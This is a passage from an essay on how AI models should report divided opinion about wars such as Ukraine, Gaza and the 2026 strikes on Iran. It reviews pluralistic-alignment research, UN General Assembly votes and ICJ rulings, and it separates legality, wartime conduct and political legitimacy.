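Accuracy might even lower the score. An honest essay against the invasion can cite 141 votes and an honest defence of it only five, so a grader looking for similar strength of evidence could mark the pair down. The measure of opposing views also gives credit for an "although" whether eighty governments or one support the view it introduces. A capable grader might notice a false vote count and object, but the criteria do not require it to check. Kryshtal's objection to such tests concerns balance after a court has assigned responsibility, but this problem arises even where no court has ruled.

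### What defenders can answer

Defenders can fairly reply that no one test has to measure everything. Anthropic asks for factual accuracy as well as even-handedness, and a developer can check separately whether a model reports votes and rulings correctly. The paired-prompt test would still catch a model that wrote a carefully argued case for Israel and a weak one for the Palestinians, or the reverse, which a fact-check of each essay alone might miss.

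Defenders of this view can also answer the charge that withholding a verdict hides what is known. A model can report that the Nuremberg tribunal judged Germany's invasion of Poland to be a war of aggression without adding its own judgement. Where no court or tribunal has ruled, as with the invasion of Ukraine, it can report votes and stated positions. Some readers will still underestimate the agreement, as Koehler's participants did, but a model can also say plainly that most governments deplored the invasion.

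These replies do not justify giving each side equal space. A model has to say when one position has far more support than another, as the Model Spec's instruction on levels of support already implies. The reasons for withholding a verdict concern the model's audience, its makers' lack of a mandate and the risk of error. Defenders can keep these reasons and give up equal space, because none of the reasons requires a model to present opinion as evenly divided.

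A user who has read each side's arguments may still ask whether an invasion was legal. Anthropic's rule discourages unsolicited opinions, but this user has asked for one. The model can honestly decline if it says that it is declining, though the user may wonder why it will assess her lease but not the invasion. It should explain that the reason is its role, not the law, and should not invent a disagreement among lawyers as an excuse.

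## The view that models should report how opinion is divided

On this third view, a model can answer a question about an invasion by reporting which governments called it unlawful, how many there were, what reasons they gave and who disagreed. The model need not add a verdict.

The main argument for reporting how opinion is divided is that users can check the report. Someone who doubts a vote count can look it up, but has no judgment to compare with a verdict on the invasion of Ukraine. The UN's record was enough to correct the German mission's count of abstentions in March 2022, without anyone having to settle the meaning of "armed attack". Russian and Ukrainian diplomats could both accept that correction, which is probably as close as anyone will get to the shared baseline that Samokhodskyi wants.

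Verdicts also depend on which model the user asks. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, gave four models the texts of 5,555 General Assembly resolutions on which states had divided, and asked each model to support, oppose or abstain on the substance, without speaking for any country. GPT-5 supported 97.3% of them, Gemini 88.5%, Claude Sonnet 77.8% and DeepSeek 37.8%. The resolutions covered subjects from food to outer space and did not include the emergency session on Ukraine, so these figures are weak evidence about war in particular. But two users who ask different models about the same resolution can easily get opposite verdicts, while the record of how states voted is the same for both.

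A government's reasons are harder to check than its vote, because only its published explanation is on record.

### Three kinds of pluralism

In AI research, "alignment" means making a system behave as people intend. **Pluralistic alignment** is the attempt to do this when people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of it.

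A model with **Overton pluralism** presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable. Under this definition, an answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it.

A model with **steerable pluralism** can faithfully adopt a perspective that the user specifies. If a user asks it to argue as Russia's lawyers would, it presents their argument without caricaturing it.

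**Distributional pluralism** means that a model gives each answer as often as some chosen population does. If a model matched the General Assembly in this way, and 181 users asked it how to vote on the March 2022 resolution, it would tell about 141 of them to vote in favour, 35 to abstain and five to vote against. Each user would see only one answer, so about one in 36 would get only Russia's position.

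A model that describes opinion uses the same numbers differently, reporting the whole split in every answer. This approach is closest to Overton pluralism with a figure attached to each view. Sorensen and colleagues warned that a badly drawn Overton window could produce false balance, and proposed that models might state how much support each answer has.

Overton pluralism leaves out unreasonable views, but a description of how states voted has to include the five that voted against, however weak their legal argument. The roadmap also treats an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if an overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. For a war, it is safer to distinguish what is true from what most people agree on, since a model may need to report that nearly everyone believes something without endorsing it.

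### The first comparison with world opinion

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tried to measure whose opinions a model's answers resembled. They built a dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, from 2,556 multiple-choice questions, with 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. Both sources put the same questions to people in many countries. The researchers recorded the probability that one Anthropic model gave to each option, then compared it with the share of respondents in each country who had chosen that option.

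When the researchers asked the questions as written, the model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers could also be far more one-sided than public opinion in any country. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. About 41% of Americans chose that option, as did 49% of people in Turkey and 83% in Russia.

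The researchers then asked how someone from a particular country would respond. This brought the answers closer to that country's opinions overall, but it sometimes produced a stereotype. When asked to answer as a Russian, the model gave a probability of 73.9% to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable and 0.5% to the view that it is acceptable. In the survey, about 31% of Russians had called it unacceptable and 42% acceptable. If the model had presented its figures as a description of Russian opinion, it would have created a false consensus around the less popular view. In a third experiment, the researchers translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but the answers did not become most similar to those of people who speak these languages.

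The study covered one model, now long out of date, and averaged opinion within each country. Durmus and colleagues also noted that the surveys were not designed to test models, and they did not claim to know how much weight each country's views should get. The survey questions concerned people's values and attitudes, which are very different from governments' positions on Article 51 of the UN Charter.

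### Can models describe opinion accurately?

The 2023 test inferred a model's "opinion" from its probabilities and did not ask it how people were divided. Later researchers found that asking makes a large difference. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) calls this difference the "knowledge-to-simulation gap", meaning that a model may be able to write down a distribution that it cannot reproduce through repeated answers.

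In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of cases. They then gave it 100 questions from Pew surveys of Americans. GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different simulated people and, separately, estimated the percentages in a single reply. The simulated people's answers put an average of 46% of opinion under the wrong options, compared with 22% for the direct estimates.

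In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models also came closer to human responses by describing them. This is encouraging for anyone who wants models to report opinion, but an error of 22 points could still turn a clear majority into an even split. Jang and colleagues also warn that accuracy may fall for populations that the training data covers poorly, and that nobody can verify an estimate in advance for a population without survey results. A model with web search can look up a recorded UN vote instead of estimating it.

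Models still match public opinion more closely in some countries than in others. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, extended the 2023 study to 66 countries and to models as recent as GPT-5, which they asked to write out percentages. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. Those prompts did not name a country, so the low scores do not show that the model would describe Egyptian opinion badly if asked about it. Telling GPT-5 to answer as a person from China raised its score for that country from 0.83 to 0.90. Unlike the 2023 study, this one found that changing the language of the prompt usually improved the match.

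Models also leave views out. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, tested eight models on 60 questions with 1,208 American participants. The models' average scores for covering people's viewpoints ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that coverage got worse once a user revealed a belief. If that holds for questions about war, a user who mentions that she supports Israel may hear less about the governments that don't.

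A model can report the correct total and still be wrong about who holds each view. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, imagine two groups of equal size. In one, 80% of people prefer option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the groups still reports the correct overall figure of 50%. Similarly, a model describing a war might give the right number of supporting states but say they were mostly African when they were mostly European. A description should therefore name states or blocs as well as count them.

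### Do the numbers favour the majority?

An international lawyer may object that vote counts do not make law, since trade, alliances and aid influence how governments vote. Defenders can accept this, because describing a vote does not claim to settle the law. But many users will take "141 to 5" as a ruling unless the model says that it isn't one. A count can also hide a ruling that does exist. For example, a model that gave only the divided vote on Srebrenica would leave out the two courts' findings of genocide. A model should report such findings before it gives the votes.

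A related complaint is that reporting how many people hold each view helps the side that already has more support. People may adopt a view because most others hold it, and governments with large diplomatic services can organise joint statements that inflate their apparent support. Models may also be biased against minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions and asked participants whether they thought most people in the country disagreed with them. Every model tested produced summaries that represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else.

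Sorensen and colleagues raised the majority problem for distributional pluralism, where a rare opinion appears only in rare answers. The problem is less serious for a description of opinion, which can always include the minority's case and explain it clearly. The space given to each view need not be proportional to its support, as long as the model states that support. Models should also distinguish silence from neutrality. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) uses models to place Middle Eastern parties on political scales and leaves a cell blank when a question does not apply to a party, because a zero would make the party look centrist. Similarly, a model should list the twelve UN members that did not vote in March 2022 as not voting, not as undecided.

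Some critics would prefer answers that both sides like. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that earns the highest approval it can from opposing groups while keeping their approval equal. The researchers observe that nobody has argued that the distribution of opinion is itself "neutral". In their study of 7,434 Americans, answers with one short paragraph for each side most often did best by this standard. But they chose 20 questions of values on which American opinion was most divided. Two equal paragraphs do little to misrepresent an evenly split public, but they could badly misrepresent the vote on Ukraine, and participants' approval would not reveal the error.

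The minority may also be right. In 1975 the General Assembly declared Zionism a form of racism, by 72 votes to 35 with 32 abstentions, and in 1991 it revoked the declaration by 111 to 25 with 13 abstentions. The two majorities can hardly both have been right, but a model that reported each vote with its date would have been accurate both times. Reporting the votes protects the model from error more than it helps the user, who still has to decide whom to believe. Agreement is weak evidence when everyone relies on the same source, as allies often do when they share intelligence. The model can help by giving each side's reasons and saying where the supporters got their facts.

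### One war, two majorities

The hardest objection is about whose opinion the model reports. Sorensen and colleagues asked who the target population should be for a general model such as ChatGPT, and the choice of population can reverse a result. The table shows the March 2022 vote on Ukraine counted in two ways. The second column weights each government's vote by its country's population, using rounded 2022 figures.

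| Government's vote | Share of the 193 UN members | Approximate share of the world's people |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of deploring Russia's conduct | 73% | 42% |
| Abstained | 18% | 51% |
| Against | 3% | 3% |
| Did not vote | 6% | 4% |

Nearly three-quarters of states voted for the resolution, but most of the world's people lived under governments that did not. China and India, which both abstained, have about 2.8 billion of the world's 8 billion people and account for most of the difference. Whether "most of the world deplored the invasion" is true therefore depends on whether one counts states or counts people by how their governments voted.

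Neither column shows what people themselves thought. Suppose surveys had found that 60% of people in the abstaining countries deplored the invasion, and 70% in the countries that voted in favour (both figures are invented). Then about 60% of the world's people would have deplored it, even if nobody in the remaining countries did. The majority would have changed sides again, although every government's vote stayed the same.

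Researchers already compare models' answers with the views of governments and publics separately. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports that models' answers about the war in 112 languages correlated at 0.57 with public views of Russia in 35 countries, and at 0.38 with the UN votes of 183 states. The two sets of countries differ, so the correlations are not strictly comparable. The public survey asked whether people viewed Russia favourably, which is a different question from whether its invasion was lawful.

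No general rule determines whose opinion a model should report. Gara found a similar difficulty when he asked models how far a party supported its country's political order just after a revolution. Their answers agreed on the facts but differed on whether to measure support for the old order or the new one, and he concluded that choosing between them was a political judgement. There is a good case for starting with states when the question is about legality, since they wrote the Charter and their practice helps to interpret it. Surveys are a better starting point for questions about public support. If a user asks only what "the world" thinks, the model should give figures for both states and the public, and label them clearly.

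## Starting a war, fighting it and having support for it are separate questions

A count of states or people is useful only if everyone counted was answering the same question. "Is Israel's war in Gaza justified?" can mean at least three things. A user might be asking whether Israel was legally entitled to resort to force (**jus ad bellum**), whether the fighting follows the rules that protect civilians and prisoners (**jus in bello**), or whether governments or publics regard the war as acceptable, regardless of its legality (**political legitimacy**).

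Much of the disagreement about what a model should do arises because people have different questions in mind. Critics who want models to speak plainly tend to choose examples backed by strong findings, such as Srebrenica. People who want models to withhold verdicts tend to worry about taking sides on whether a war deserves support. If a user asks whether the International Court of Justice (ICJ) has found that Israel committed genocide in Gaza, neither group has reason to object to "No, it has not ruled yet." They still disagree when a question is precise but nobody with authority has answered it, for example whether the scale of Israel's campaign was lawful.

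### Why the law keeps the start of a war apart from its conduct

Ukraine has a strong claim to be a lawful defender, but the Geneva Conventions still bind its soldiers, and killing a prisoner is a war crime whichever army does it. The UN human rights office reported in March 2023 that both Ukrainian and Russian forces had executed enemy soldiers who had surrendered.

A Russian soldier captured by Ukraine also keeps the protections of a prisoner of war, even if the invasion was unlawful. Ukraine may not torture him or prosecute him merely for fighting. It can prosecute him for war crimes, as it did in May 2022 with Vadim Shishimarin, a sergeant who pleaded guilty to shooting a civilian. The leaders who ordered the invasion are responsible for the invasion itself.

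Governments wrote the rules this way because nearly every side in a war claims to be defending itself. If an army had to feed prisoners only when the other side was fighting lawfully, each army would decide that the other was fighting unlawfully. A soldier who faced punishment just for being on the wrong side would have less reason to spare civilians. And most of the people the rules protect had no say in starting the war.

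Some philosophers find it morally odd that the law treats soldiers on both sides of a war alike. Jeff McMahan argued in *Killing in War* (2009) that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause are not the moral equals of those who resist them. But he accepted that the law should keep doing so, partly because people cannot agree during a war on which side is just.

The separation applies to Hamas too. Whatever right Palestinians may have to resist an occupation, it does not include killing civilians or taking hostages. The ICJ's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2024), its first order on Gaza, stressed that international humanitarian law, the law of wartime conduct, binds every party to the conflict. It also called for the immediate release of the hostages.

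"Proportionality" causes confusion because it means something different in each body of law. For the resort to force, the test is whether the campaign as a whole goes beyond what is necessary to deal with the armed attack. For wartime conduct, the test applies to each strike, which is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. A campaign could therefore be proportionate overall but include unlawful strikes, or consist entirely of lawful strikes but continue long after self-defence had stopped justifying it. If a model's answer is "experts disagree about whether Israel's response was proportionate", the user can't tell which kind of proportionality the experts disagree about.

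Whether a state has committed genocide is a separate question from whether it started or fought a war lawfully, because the Genocide Convention applies in peace as well as in war. When Israel told the ICJ that its aims in Gaza were legitimate, the South African Presidency replied in *Presidency notes ICJ order of 21 May 2026* (2026) that self-defence is no defence to genocide, whether or not Israel's claim of self-defence is correct. South Africa is Israel's opponent in the case, but it is right about the law on this point. Israel mainly argues that it had no intent to commit genocide, not that self-defence would excuse it.

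### Five questions about Gaza

| Question | What courts and UN bodies have said | Israel's answer | Undecided as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could Israel invoke self-defence after 7 October 2023? | No international court has ruled. In 2004 the ICJ advised that Article 51 did not justify Israel's wall in the West Bank. | Yes. Hamas had attacked it, was firing rockets and held hostages. | Whether Article 51 covers an attack by an armed group from territory that Israel may itself occupy |
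| Did self-defence cover the scale of the response? | No international court has ruled. | Yes. Its aims were to remove Hamas's military and governing power and rescue the hostages. | Whether the campaign as a whole was necessary and proportionate |
| Did particular conduct break the law of war? | A UN commission reported war crimes by Israeli forces and Palestinian armed groups in June 2024. The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants in November 2024. | It attacks military targets and tries to limit harm to civilians, some of whom may die in lawful strikes. | The guilt of the individuals accused, and the lawfulness of many separate incidents |
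| Has Israel committed genocide in Gaza? | The ICJ has issued binding interim orders but made no finding. A UN commission concluded in September 2025 that it had. | No. It has been fighting Hamas and has no intent to destroy the Palestinians. | The ICJ's judgment, including whether it has jurisdiction |
| Is Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory lawful? | The ICJ advised in July 2024 that Israel's continued presence is unlawful. | It called the request for the opinion an abuse of the judicial process, and says it no longer occupies Gaza. | How the opinion applies to events in Gaza after 7 October 2023 |

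Lawyers disagree about whether Israel could invoke self-defence, partly because of who attacked and from where. Hamas and other armed groups killed more than 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 240, according to the ICJ's order. If a neighbouring state had done this, few would doubt it was an armed attack. But in its 2004 opinion on the wall, the ICJ described Article 51 of the UN Charter as concerning attacks by one state on another, and noted that the threat Israel cited came from territory Israel controlled. Many governments have since argued that a state can defend itself against armed groups, and several said so about Israel in October 2023. Israel had also withdrawn its settlers and permanent military presence from Gaza in 2005, so lawyers argue over whether it still controlled Gaza in the relevant legal sense.

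A lawyer who thinks that Israel could invoke self-defence might still conclude that the campaign went too far or lasted too long. No vote or statement about Israel's "right to defend itself" settles whether it did. Governments' statements and General Assembly votes are evidence of their views only on the question each text addressed.

The International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over their wartime conduct. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that both were responsible for war crimes, including starvation as a method of warfare, and for crimes against humanity. They also issued a warrant for the Hamas commander Mohammed Deif, but closed his case after learning that he had died. Even a conviction for starving civilians would not establish that Israel had no right to fight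 Hamas.

### What the ICJ has ordered Israel to do

South Africa brought its case against Israel under the Genocide Convention in December 2023. The Convention limits what the court can decide, as it does in Ukraine's case against Russia, so the judgment will not settle whether Israel was entitled to use force after 7 October or whether each strike complied with the law of war.

In January 2024 the International Court of Justice voted fifteen to two to order Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent acts of genocide against Palestinians in Gaza, and to ensure that its forces committed none. By sixteen votes to one, it ordered Israel to prevent and punish incitement to genocide and to enable humanitarian aid. Aharon Barak, the judge Israel chose, voted for the orders on incitement and aid.

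Like the 2022 order against Russia, these provisional measures are binding, but the judges said they did not have to establish a breach at this stage. They also did not order the suspension of military operations that South Africa had requested, although the 2022 order had required Russia to suspend its own. They said only that their measures need not match those requested, which does not amount to approval of the campaign.

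In its January order, the ICJ found that some of the *rights* South Africa asserted were plausible, including the right of Palestinians in Gaza to be protected from genocide. It also found a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to those rights. Journalists often misreport the first finding. NPR (2025), for example, wrote that the court had ruled it "plausible that Israel has violated the terms of the Genocide Convention". Joan Donoghue, who presided over the order, corrected the same misreading in a BBC interview after leaving the court. The confusion is understandable, since the judges cited deaths, displacement and statements by Israeli officials before concluding that the rights were plausible. A model that repeats NPR's sentence presents a test for interim protection as a provisional verdict against Israel.

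An American federal judge, Jeffrey White, did come closer to that verdict. As NPR also reports, he wrote in January 2024 that there were indications the siege of Gaza "plausibly falls within the international prohibition against genocide". He dismissed the case because he thought courts could not intervene in American foreign policy. A model could quote him but should not attribute his words to the ICJ.

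The ICJ issued further orders in March and May 2024. Gungor (2026), in *South Africa accuses Israel of defying UN court's orders*, reports that the court demanded an end to military operations in Rafah, a city in southern Gaza. The May order's wording was less clear. It required Israel to halt its offensive and any other action in Rafah "which may inflict" conditions of life that could destroy the Palestinian group in whole or in part. Judges disagreed about whether this qualification applied to the offensive or only to other action. In August 2026 South Africa told the ICJ that Israel had not complied with any of the three orders. Israel disputes such claims, and the judges have yet to rule on them.

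The ICJ's judges are unlikely to rule soon. Israel filed its main written defence in March 2026 and objected to the court's jurisdiction. South Africa has until 22 November 2027 to reply, and Israel then has until 22 May 2029 to respond. The Jerusalem Post (2026) expects no further hearings before late 2029 or 2030.

### The commission's finding and the Myanmar judgment

In September 2025, a UN commission of inquiry found that Israel had committed four of the five acts in the Genocide Convention's definition: killing members of the group, causing them serious harm, imposing conditions meant to destroy the group, and imposing measures to prevent births. It also found that Israel had acted with genocidal intent. Israel rejected the finding. According to NPR, such findings carry no enforcement power but could influence courts.

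The commission applied a lower standard of proof than the ICJ will. It asked whether there were reasonable grounds for its conclusions, whereas the ICJ requires "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide, according to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), a summary by an international law firm. The ICJ could therefore reject the genocide claim even if the commission applied its own standard correctly. A model should say that "a UN commission of inquiry found" genocide rather than "the UN found" it, which suggests a decision by the whole organisation.

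In November 2026 the ICJ found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017. Kryshtal's description of Myanmar therefore now meets even a strict court test. The court also addressed an argument that matters for Gaza, Myanmar's claim that it was responding to attacks by insurgents. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) explains that the judges kept their demanding test, under which genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from a pattern of conduct, but held that such intent can exist alongside other aims, including a military objective.

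The Myanmar judgment weakens any argument that Israel cannot have had genocidal intent because it was trying to destroy Hamas, but it does not show that Israel had that intent. Outlook India's *Rohingya Genocide Verdict* notes that the judgment binds only the parties, though its reasoning may persuade judges in later cases, and the evidence about Gaza is different. Lawyers also disagree about how the judgment changed the law. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, argue that the judgment makes genocide harder to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. A model can report the result as settled for Myanmar and its effect on other cases as disputed.

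### What the ICJ said about the occupation

The July 2024 advisory opinion concerned the West Bank, East Jerusalem and Gaza, which Israel has occupied since 1967. The ICJ's *The Court gives its Advisory Opinion and responds to the questions* (2024) shows the judges applying the two bodies of law separately. Under the law of war, an occupation remains an occupation however long it lasts, and the occupying state has duties to the people living there. The judges used the UN Charter and other general rules to decide whether that state may remain. They concluded that Israel's presence was unlawful because Israel had annexed territory and denied the Palestinians self-determination, and that its security concerns could not override the ban on acquiring territory by force.

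Becker reports in *Introductory Note to Legal Consequences Arising from the Policies and Practices* that the judges voted 11 to 4 that Israel's presence was unlawful and 14 to 1 that Israel had a duty to stop new settlement activity and evacuate settlers. A model that reported only the second vote would make the judges look more united about the occupation than they were.

The opinion is not binding. But if the judges described the law correctly, the obligations they identified bind Israel anyway, because those obligations come from the Charter and other existing rules.

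The opinion also left several questions about Gaza unanswered. It did not address Israel's response to the attack of 7 October, as the Atlantic Council's *Israel claims it is no longer occupying the Gaza Strip* points out, or decide whether a state can claim self-defence against people whose territory it unlawfully occupies. Some lawyers argue that it cannot, while others reply that it can still defend its own population from attack. A model should not infer from the unlawfulness of the occupation that Israel had no right to respond, or from the attack of 7 October that the occupation is lawful.

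### "Illegal but legitimate"

NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 to stop Yugoslav forces from attacking ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. No NATO member had suffered an armed attack. An independent commission called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". It considered the campaign legitimate because it thought diplomacy had failed and the bombing had freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression.

The phrase covers two of the three questions. The third, NATO's conduct during the war, was disputed separately. When NATO bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade, killing 16 people, Amnesty International called the attack a war crime, but the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided not to open an investigation. Someone could consistently think that the war was unlawful, that it deserved support and that this strike was a crime.

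The Kosovo phrase "illegal but legitimate" returned after the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, two Israeli law professors, wrote in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) that international lawyers broadly agreed the strikes were illegal, but many Western governments supported them or declined to condemn them. Belgium's foreign minister came closest to the Kosovo phrase, saying that the operation did not comply with international norms but was "justified for global security". Germany's chancellor said that this was not the time to lecture allies. Spain and Italy rejected the operation's legality, while France criticised its legality but blamed Iran for the wider escalation.

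Shany and Cohen suggested two explanations besides reluctance to upset the American president. Some governments may have regarded the strikes as illegal but legitimate, because Iran's rulers had killed thousands of protesters in January 2026, threatened their neighbours and pursued nuclear weapons, and the Security Council had failed to stop them. Others may have been reviving an older "right of self-preservation", under which a state facing a threat to its existence could act outside the ordinary limits on self-defence. Shany and Cohen warned that what one leader considers moral another may not, and called the revival of self-preservation "highly problematic" because any state could abuse it.

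*Aggression, Plain and Simple* (Just Security, 2026) rejected both explanations. It argued that the Kosovo idea applied to operations designed to prevent atrocities, and that neither the United States nor Israel had presented the strikes that way. Neither had sought approval from the Security Council or the General Assembly, or proposed a rule that they would let other states use. Governments that stayed quiet might have feared Washington or liked the likely result. The article warned that if their silence could make an attack legitimate, a few powerful states and their friends could excuse aggression.

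The critics are right that Iran fits the Kosovo precedent poorly. Their point about seeking approval is less decisive, because NATO did not ask the Security Council to authorise its bombing either. But NATO said its purpose was to protect people from atrocities, which gave other governments a standard for judging the campaign, whereas the United States and Israel relied mainly on self-defence. Trump claimed Iran was going to attack first, his UN ambassador cited 47 years of Iranian hostility, and Israel said it was continuing an existing armed conflict.

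Shany and Cohen still have a point about how governments reacted, since the Belgian minister's statement shows that at least one official thought an operation could be both illegal and justified. But a few such statements wouldn't show that most of the quiet governments agreed with him, because their silence might equally reflect fear, loyalty or uncertainty about the facts.

Both sides think the February 2026 strikes were unlawful. They disagree about legitimacy and how the law should respond to it. It would be false balance for a model to cite this exchange as evidence that lawyers were divided over legality.

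A model also should not assume that this agreement extends to other strikes on Iran. Shany and Cohen defended Israel's operation of June 2025 as self-defence against an ongoing attack by Iran and its allies. They found the 2026 operation harder to justify, because ceasefires had since reduced the fighting and the earlier strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme.

### One item for each question

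Anyone who wants to score a model's answer should therefore divide it into items, with one item for each precisely worded question, and should never give a whole war a single score for balance. Suppose a user asks whether the 2026 attack on Iran was justified, and a model gives this invented answer:

"International lawyers broadly agree that the strikes were unlawful. Critics of the strikes have also called Iran's retaliation against neighbouring states unlawful. Governments everywhere have condemned the American and Israeli attack."

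The statement about lawyers matches what both Shany and Cohen and their critics reported. The statement about retaliation is also accurate, since those critics described Iran's response as a series of unlawful attacks. But the statement about governments is false consensus, because Canada, Australia, Ukraine and Albania expressed support and several other governments avoided judging the operation's legality.

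Now suppose a second model writes that lawyers are evenly split over the strikes, describes the retaliation correctly, and reports that governments' reactions ranged from support to condemnation. The table compares the two accounts.

| Question | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did lawyers think the strikes were lawful? | Accurate | False balance |
| Did critics of the strikes think Iran's retaliation was lawful? | Accurate | Accurate |
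| Did governments accept the strikes? | False consensus | Accurate |
| Share correct | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Both answers score 67%, but they mislead users in opposite directions. The first makes the United States and Israel look more isolated than they were, and the second makes their legal case look stronger than it was. A developer who saw only the total would not know which fault to fix in each model.

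A score that records the direction of each error can hide even more, because opposite errors cancel out when averaged. If an answer makes lawyers look 50 percentage points less united than they are and governments 50 points more united, the errors of −50 and +50 average zero, the same score as a perfect answer.

Auditors can still bias a test through their choice of questions. Five questions about Israeli strikes and none about hostage-taking would produce a lopsided account of Gaza, even if the auditors scored every answer correctly. Publishing the questions before testing at least lets critics propose missing ones. Auditors should also avoid counting one mistake several times, as they would if three questions all depended on knowing that the ICJ has not ruled on genocide.

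A model does not need to explain all these distinctions to every user. Someone who asks whether the ICJ has ruled on genocide in Gaza can get a one-sentence answer. If someone asks whether a war was "justified", the model can say which question it is answering and offer to address the others.

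## What UN votes, statements and silence show about states' views

Anyone describing governments' views on a precise question, such as whether a war was lawful, has to infer them from votes on negotiated texts, published statements and silence, because nobody polls governments on such questions. Votes are the easiest of these to count, but they are also easy to misuse because people tend to quote the numbers without the text.

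### What the Ukraine resolutions asserted

The UN General Assembly has voted on Russia's war many times since 2022. The table lists the best-known of these votes and a later one in the Third Committee, where all UN members consider human rights questions.

| Vote | What states voted on | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Deploring Russia's aggression as a violation of Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, and demanding withdrawal | 141 | 5 | 35 |
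| October 2022 | Declaring Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions invalid | 143 | 5 | 35 |
| February 2023 | A just and lasting peace in line with the Charter, and Russian withdrawal | 141 | 7 | 32 |
| February 2025 | Ukraine's territorial integrity, a lasting peace, and the earlier demand for withdrawal | 93 | 18 | 65 |
| February 2026 | An immediate ceasefire, the return of prisoners and deported civilians, and Ukraine's territorial integrity | 107 | 12 | 51 |
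| November 2026 (Third Committee) | Human rights in Russian-occupied territory | 77 | 17 | 73 |

The March 2022 resolution came closest to addressing whether Russia's invasion of Ukraine was lawful, because it cited Article 2(4), the UN Charter's ban on using force. Later resolutions increasingly concerned how the war should end. A model that compares only the yes votes might conclude that dozens of governments had changed their minds about the invasion, even though most of them had been voting on a different question.

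The UN's *At 3-Year Mark of Russian Federation's Invasion* describes two rival drafts before the General Assembly in February 2025, one from Ukraine and European states and the other from the United States, which had just opened peace talks with Russia. The American draft called for a swift end to the conflict without mentioning that Russia had invaded. France proposed amendments on behalf of European states to add the invasion and Ukraine's territorial integrity. The Assembly accepted them and adopted the amended text by 93 votes to 8, with 73 abstentions. Ukraine's text also received 93 votes, but 18 states voted against it. The United States was one of them, and it abstained on its own amended text. Hours later, the Security Council passed the American text in its original wording (UN Geneva, 2025). Some of the 18 states objected to Ukraine's draft itself or to its timing, so it would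 be wrong to count them all as believing that Russia had acted lawfully.

Governments that abstained in February 2026 gave reasons that had little to do with the legality of Russia's invasion. According to the United Nations, the United States thought some of the wording would distract from negotiations, China wanted the parties to keep building consensus, and the Gulf states cited the diplomacy then under way. Describing the 51 abstainers as undecided about whether Russia broke the UN Charter would be false balance.

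A model could also make the opposite error by attributing claims from the speeches to the states that voted. The Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, said in remarks delivered by a deputy that Russia had started the war in "blatant violation of our Charter". That statement was not in the summary of what the 107 states adopted, so a model should attribute it to her.

### The attempt to single out two paragraphs

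Before the February 2026 vote, the United States tried to separate two paragraphs from the rest of the resolution. Baerbock said in an interview, reported in Adnkronos' *Ukraine, UN General Assembly calls for immediate ceasefire and lasting peace* (2026), that these paragraphs tied a just and lasting peace to the UN Charter and to Ukraine's sovereignty and territorial integrity. The attempt failed by 69 votes to 11, with 62 abstentions, according to Euromaidan Press' *UNGA backs Ukraine's peace resolution with 107 votes* (2026).

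This vote is a clearer measure of support for Ukraine's territorial integrity than the final vote, because governments could not have been voting mainly for a ceasefire or for the return of children. Of the governments that took a side, 86% opposed the American motion, but they made up only 36% of all UN members. At least 38 governments that voted for the full resolution did not vote to keep these paragraphs.

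The vote is also weaker evidence of states' views than some headlines suggested. UNifeed's *UN / Ukraine General Assembly* (2026) calls the American request a "motion for division" that aimed to delete the two paragraphs. Such a motion asks the Assembly to vote separately on part of a text, so that members can drop that part and keep the rest. Arab News' *US abstains in UN vote voicing support for Ukraine* (2026) likewise describes a request for a separate vote. A government might oppose the motion because it cares about borders or because it dislikes reopening a negotiated text. It might abstain because it sees the matter as a quarrel between allies, so the 62 abstentions do not show that 62 governments were indifferent to Ukraine's borders.

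### Fifty-five per cent, or ninety

Even with the text fixed, the same vote yields very different percentages. These are the figures for the February 2026 resolution.

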